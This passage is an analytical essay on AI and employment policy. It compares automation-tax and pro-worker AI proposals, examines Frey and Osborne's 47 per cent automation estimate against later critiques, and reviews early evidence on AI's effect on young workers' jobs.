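Equal rates do not restore the original choice here, because the tax applies to only half of the machine's yearly cost. The last row uses the rates that Acemoglu and his two co-authors calculated to be best for the United States. The example assumes that the worker's take-home pay stays fixed and the employer bears the whole labour tax. If part of the tax came out of take-home pay, the distortion would be smaller. Taxes change the choice only where the two costs are close. A machine that did the work for half the price would be the cheaper option in every row.

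In the economists' model, moving from the tax system of the 2010s to their preferred rates would raise employment by about 4 per cent. They also consider a more modest reform, an automation tax of about 10 per cent, which would raise employment by 1.14 per cent. The tax would apply only where machines replace people in tasks that people do comparatively well, because automating those tasks saves little and workers still lose their jobs. Officials would have to identify those tasks, which is hard if nobody can tell from a tool's design whom it will replace.

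However, some evidence suggests that cheaper equipment can help firms to expand as well as to replace people. Acemoglu and his co-authors cite a study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, who compared American counties with more and less exposure to a tax break for equipment. Employment was 2 per cent higher in the more exposed counties, and wages did not change. ITIF (2020) objected on similar grounds to an MIT report that recommended higher taxes on machinery, and predicted that the taxes would significantly lower wage growth. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* adds that critics of supermarket self-checkouts overlook the useful work cashiers can do when they are not at the till. These objections are stronger against raising taxes on all machinery than against cutting taxes on labour, which in the 2020 model would have created many more jobs than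 the cuts in capital taxes since 2000.

### The pro-worker proposals of 2026

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson share Tyson and Zysman's belief that policy can redirect AI, but they set a stricter standard for a good tool. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five types of technological change and consider only one, the creation of new tasks, unambiguously pro-worker. A tool that lets beginners do an expert's job may reduce the value of the expertise, so Komatsu's excavator, which Zysman and Kenney use as an example of augmentation, might not meet this standard.

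Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that government may have reason to act even when managers understand their interests perfectly well. Where workers have scarce knowledge and can demand high pay, a firm may profit from making them replaceable even if total productivity falls. Zysman and his co-authors often blame mistaken beliefs about labour, which better advice could correct, but a consultancy that promotes augmentation would have little to offer a firm that profits in this way.

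Four of their nine proposals largely overlap with the levers above: more equal taxes on labour and capital, research grants, stronger competition policy and worker voice. Three others would have the government use its purchasing power in health care and education, hire AI experts, and run competitions for useful tools. The last two concern expertise: legal protection for workers whose output firms use to train AI, and looser licensing rules, so that a paralegal with good tools could do some of a lawyer's work.

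Acemoglu and colleagues want to change which tools firms build and buy, and none of their nine proposals is a wage floor, an income supplement or a benefits scheme. Most of what Tyson and Zysman recommend protects workers whichever tools firms choose. That protection is useful because the same tool can serve opposite purposes. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks with Amazon's Flex app, which hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the underlying technology differs little, and cannot say which use will prevail. If a government subsidised the assistant, employers could still use it for surveillance.

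By mid-2026, American states had mostly tried a third approach, keeping AI out of particular jobs and decisions. Brookings reports that Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals in 2025. Several states followed a 2024 California law that requires human judgement in sensitive decisions, such as those on health insurance benefits. New York bills to tax firms that replace workers, or to deny those firms subsidies, had not passed, and the federal government was mostly at an impasse. These laws show that governments can restrict the use of AI, but they give little evidence of whether taxes and subsidies can persuade firms to choose augmentation.

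### Who gets to choose

Tyson and Zysman call the sharing of AI's gains a "societal choice". The phrase hides the fact that some people have far more say than others, and that those who would gain most from a new policy may have too little power to get it.

Tyson and Zysman observe that American business decisions reflect shareholders' interests and that workers have little voice in them. Kenney and colleagues tell policymakers to ask who has the power to make the choices, and what goals and incentives those people have. In *Transformation or Structural Change?* (2021), Kenney, Zysman and Bearson describe market rules as the product of political fights. They also point out that a large platform can add a service and win the market before a government has considered any rules.

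They do not explain how the weaker side could win such a fight. Stronger unions would help workers get better laws, but workers need political strength to get the laws that would strengthen unions. Brookings found that the American workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI are also the least likely to belong to a union. In California, workers won a law in 2019 that made it harder for firms to treat them as contractors. A year later, voters exempted app-based drivers through a ballot measure financed by Uber, Lyft and other platforms.

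At Davos, Tyson herself gave governments a modest role, saying that in a market system companies would ultimately make these decisions and policymakers would have to respond. She then asked the panel what could encourage firms to augment their workers when so many had a natural incentive to replace them.

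## How the argument compares with forecasts of job loss

Firms can replace workers only where machines can do the work, and economists have tried to measure how much work that is. The best-known estimate is that 47 per cent of American employment is at high risk of computerisation. Zysman and Kenney have disputed it since 2017. Some of their objections apply to the estimate itself, while others apply only to reading it as a forecast of unemployment.

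### What the 47 per cent measures

The figure comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), an Oxford working paper later published in a journal in 2017. Frey and Osborne started from a US government database that describes the tasks and abilities each occupation requires. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations they felt sure about and labelled each 1 or 0. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought current computer-controlled equipment, given enough data, could do every task in it.

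They then had to extend these labels to all 702 occupations in their data. They assumed that three engineering bottlenecks would limit automation for a decade or two, and chose nine ratings from the database to measure how much each occupation involves these bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | Ratings used | Job that needs little of it | Job that needs a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work space | Telemarketer | Surgeon |
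| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts | Court clerk | Fashion designer |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others | Dishwasher | Public relations specialist |

A statistical classifier learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the nine ratings relate to the labels. It gave every occupation a score, *f*, and converted the score into a probability of computerisation:

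P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70 per cent, the level at which Frey and Osborne began to call the risk high. To test the classifier, they trained it on a random half of the labelled occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.89. So the group had given similar labels to jobs with similar ratings. The test could not show that the labels were right, because nobody had yet automated the jobs.

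Frey and Osborne counted the people who worked in each occupation in 2010. About 47 per cent were in high-risk occupations, 19 per cent in medium-risk ones and 33 per cent in low-risk ones. The data covered 138 million jobs, so the high-risk group comes to roughly 65 million. These are people whose whole occupation a machine could technically take over. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance.

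Frey and Osborne did not keep to this throughout, since they also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline and expected a first wave of automation in transport, office support and production, followed by a plateau. This gave readers some reason to take the 47 per cent for a forecast.

### Why another method gives 9 per cent

Three years later, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, put the American figure at 9 per cent. They kept Frey and Osborne's scores but objected to giving everyone in an occupation the same score. They estimated how the scores vary with people's tasks, education and other characteristics, using a survey in which individuals report what they do at work. They then predicted a score for each worker and counted those at 70 per cent or above.

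Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98 per cent probability of computerisation, so the 47 per cent includes all of them. But only 24 per cent of these clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The others do some work that Arntz and colleagues considered hard to automate, which lowers their estimated risk of automation.

The lower figure offers limited reassurance, for two reasons. Predictions from a regression are usually less extreme than the scores it was fitted to, so fewer workers would pass the 70 per cent line even if their tasks explained very little of the variation in those scores. And a bookkeeper who meets clients may still lose the job, because if software keeps the ledgers, one person can meet the clients that three used to serve. Neither estimate measures how many people a firm would keep.

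Arntz and colleagues also applied the method to 20 other countries and found shares ranging from 6 per cent in Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Germany and Austria. Differences in the mix of industries and occupations explained little of the gap between most countries and the United States. People in the same occupation did different tasks in different countries, which is what Zysman and his co-authors would expect if employers organise work differently. Arntz and colleagues suggest workplace organisation as one reason, along with education and earlier investment in automation.

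### Which objections count against the study

Zysman and Kenney object that a list of existing jobs leaves out the work that new technology creates. In 2017 they gave data analysts, app developers, YouTubers, social media consultants and Uber drivers as examples. Frey and Osborne would agree, since they studied only the jobs of 2010 and only the losses. They offered their estimate as a guide to how many new jobs the economy would need. The objection is valid against anyone who reads their 47 per cent estimate as a net loss of jobs. But new work can also be at risk of automation. Frey and Osborne put most transport workers, a group that includes Uber drivers, at high risk.

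The objection that firms recombine tasks counts against Frey and Osborne's study. Zysman and Kenney expect nearly every job to lose some functions and gain others. They cite James Bessen's finding that cash machines had little effect on total employment at banks, and research suggesting that even routine factory work is less routine than it looks. Frey and Osborne scored each occupation as a fixed bundle of tasks, and acknowledged that they did not capture cases where automating one task frees a worker for another. But firms can also rearrange work in ways that make it easier to automate. Warehouse robots could not find their way around by sight, so the firm Kiva Systems stuck bar codes on the floor. Making parts of a house in a factory removes much of the variation that robots cannot handle on a building site. Frey and Osborne tried to allow for such changes when they labelled jobs.

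Zysman and Kenney also argue that automation is an economic and social process as much as a technical one. Frey and Osborne concede this and give examples. Britain mechanised cotton spinning first because its wages were high relative to the price of machinery, and in 2011 its government dropped a £12.7 billion system of electronic patient records after doctors resisted it. The most important disagreement between the two pairs is about what politics and economics change, and the 47 per cent estimate has no bearing on it. Frey and Osborne think that politics and prices mostly affect the timing. They argue that labour is the scarce factor in the long run, so wages will rise relative to the cost of capital and make computerisation ever more profitable. Zysman and Kenney think that politics and business strategy also affect the outcome, including which tools people develop.

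In 2018 Zysman and Kenney added that the displacement was "not, in fact, evident". That was a fair reply to people who expected mass unemployment within a few years. It came too early to count as evidence against Frey and Osborne, because they had spoken of perhaps a decade or two and only five years had passed. A lack of job losses also cannot refute a claim about what machines could do, since the machines may have been too expensive or managers may not yet have reorganised the work.

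Zysman and Kenney also misdescribed Frey and Osborne's study. In 2017 they wrote that by the most dramatic estimate automation "will displace 47% of all tasks", and complained that others had jumped too quickly from tasks to jobs. But Frey and Osborne had classified whole occupations from the start, and had written about what computers could do, not what they would do. If machines took over 47 per cent of all tasks, spread evenly, most people would keep a job with about half its old content, whereas if they took over occupations employing 47 per cent of workers, those workers would need new occupations. Zysman and Kenney's objection about recombined tasks applies best to the study's use of whole occupations, which their description left out.

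### Where the two sides agree

Writing in 2022, Tyson and Zysman expected machines to displace many people, and they cited the history of automation that Frey wrote after his work with Osborne. Frey and Osborne describe jobs being lost to machines and others being created as productive industries expand, which is close to Tyson and Zysman's own account of displacement and productivity. Frey and Osborne thought the earlier fear of permanent technological unemployment had proved exaggerated, but they were less confident about the future.

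The two sides mostly answer different questions. Frey and Osborne ask what computers could do in place of people, while Zysman and his co-authors ask what firms and governments will do with that ability. Someone could accept Frey and Osborne's estimate of 47 per cent and still believe that policy will decide what happens to those workers. The estimate would even help a government decide where to act. Zysman and Kenney worry that managers and investors will treat it as a prediction and make it come true.

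Frey and Osborne predicted that computers would mainly replace people in low-skill, low-wage jobs, including many service jobs, and so end the long decline of middle-wage jobs. Tyson and Zysman instead expected that decline to continue and many badly paid service jobs to survive. Generative AI casts doubt on both forecasts because it is good at tasks that graduates do.

### How the technical assumptions have aged

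Frey and Osborne were right that machine learning would spread beyond routine work, and wrote in 2013 that even software engineering might soon be largely computerisable. They were less accurate about the bottlenecks that would limit automation. They thought that occupations requiring a high degree of creative intelligence were unlikely to be automated in the next decades, and gave subtle jokes as an example of something a computer would struggle to produce. They also noted that chat programs still failed to pass for human. Generative models now write fluent text in almost any style, and Frey and Osborne have since revised their bottlenecks to take account of these models.

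Zysman's side later made a stronger technical assumption than the forecasters had. In *Governing AI* (2020), Zysman and Nitzberg described machine learning as a form of statistical inference that works only in well-specified domains. They argued that because it finds correlations in its training data, it cannot reason about causes, understand emotion or exercise judgement. They thought a system could answer questions about a book on rocketry by matching text, but could never build a rocket from it. They advised governments to concentrate on narrow AI rather than machines with general abilities, which did not exist.

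By 2026 a single system could do many kinds of office work. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released that year, the model fills out online forms, updates customer records, does internet research, analyses scientific data, and installs and tests software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Zysman and Nitzberg may have been right about how such systems learn, but they were wrong to infer from this that the systems would stay narrow.

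Systems with this range still fall short of a capable employee. The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, as employees do, and Epoch grades the results as it would grade a person's. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65 per cent. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for employees.

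These are the tasks of one small research organisation, and the standard is high. A firm can cut jobs before a model equals its staff. It may accept somewhat worse work at a much lower price, or keep one experienced person to correct the model's output and stop hiring juniors. It could also give the model to the juniors and take on more projects. While models are good but unreliable, firms have several workable ways to use them, so the argument about deployment applies well.

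Zysman's argument would apply less well to a model that met the required standard without human help. A firm would then gain little from training people, and price competition would push it to replace them, so managers would have less choice. Governments could still decide on taxes, income support, and which decisions the law reserves for people, and their choices would affect far more of the population. Tyson and Zysman's expectation that there will be enough jobs would also be less secure, because they assumed that AI would stay narrow.

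### What has happened to employment

The most detailed evidence so far is about young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm and found that, by September 2025, these young workers' employment had fallen by 16 per cent in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones. Experienced workers' employment stayed stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it.

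That last result seems to support the view that how a tool is used matters more than its existence. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted by occupation, so we cannot tell from the result whether managers chose to automate or the nature of the work left them little alternative. A better test would compare firms that employ people in the same occupation but use the same model differently.

They extended the data to June 2026 in a revision that August. 冷眸 (2026) reports the new figures in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. On a descriptive measure, the gap between exposed young workers and their less exposed peers grew from about 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent. It came mainly from reduced hiring and less from dismissals. The data showed no sign of widespread displacement across workers of all ages.

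The 19 per cent is a gap relative to past trends, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present it as a description, not a causal estimate. The gap narrows when they control for education, and part of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in some national surveys. The results depend more on the choice of statistical model once the researchers control for changes in firms' overall hiring.

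A second American study, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), found no such effect in the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who want a job but are not looking for one, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

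Both studies could be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is missing from the payrolls of an occupation exposed to AI but is not unemployed. If many graduates have taken jobs like this, the harm would show up in their pay and prospects, where Tyson and Zysman expected it.

Both studies cover only the United States, so they cannot separate the effects of policy from those of technology. Researchers who compare countries have to allow for differences in industries, the speed of AI adoption and the state of each economy. They may also find little difference between them at first, even if policy matters a good deal, because under almost any labour law firms can save money by leaving a post empty.

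Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, study what happens after firms in 41 countries adopt AI. They divide the change in a firm's demand for labour into the effect of higher productivity across the firm and the effect of changes in each type of worker's tasks. To isolate the effect of policy, researchers would also have to compare similar firms that adopted the same tools at the same time under different labour laws.
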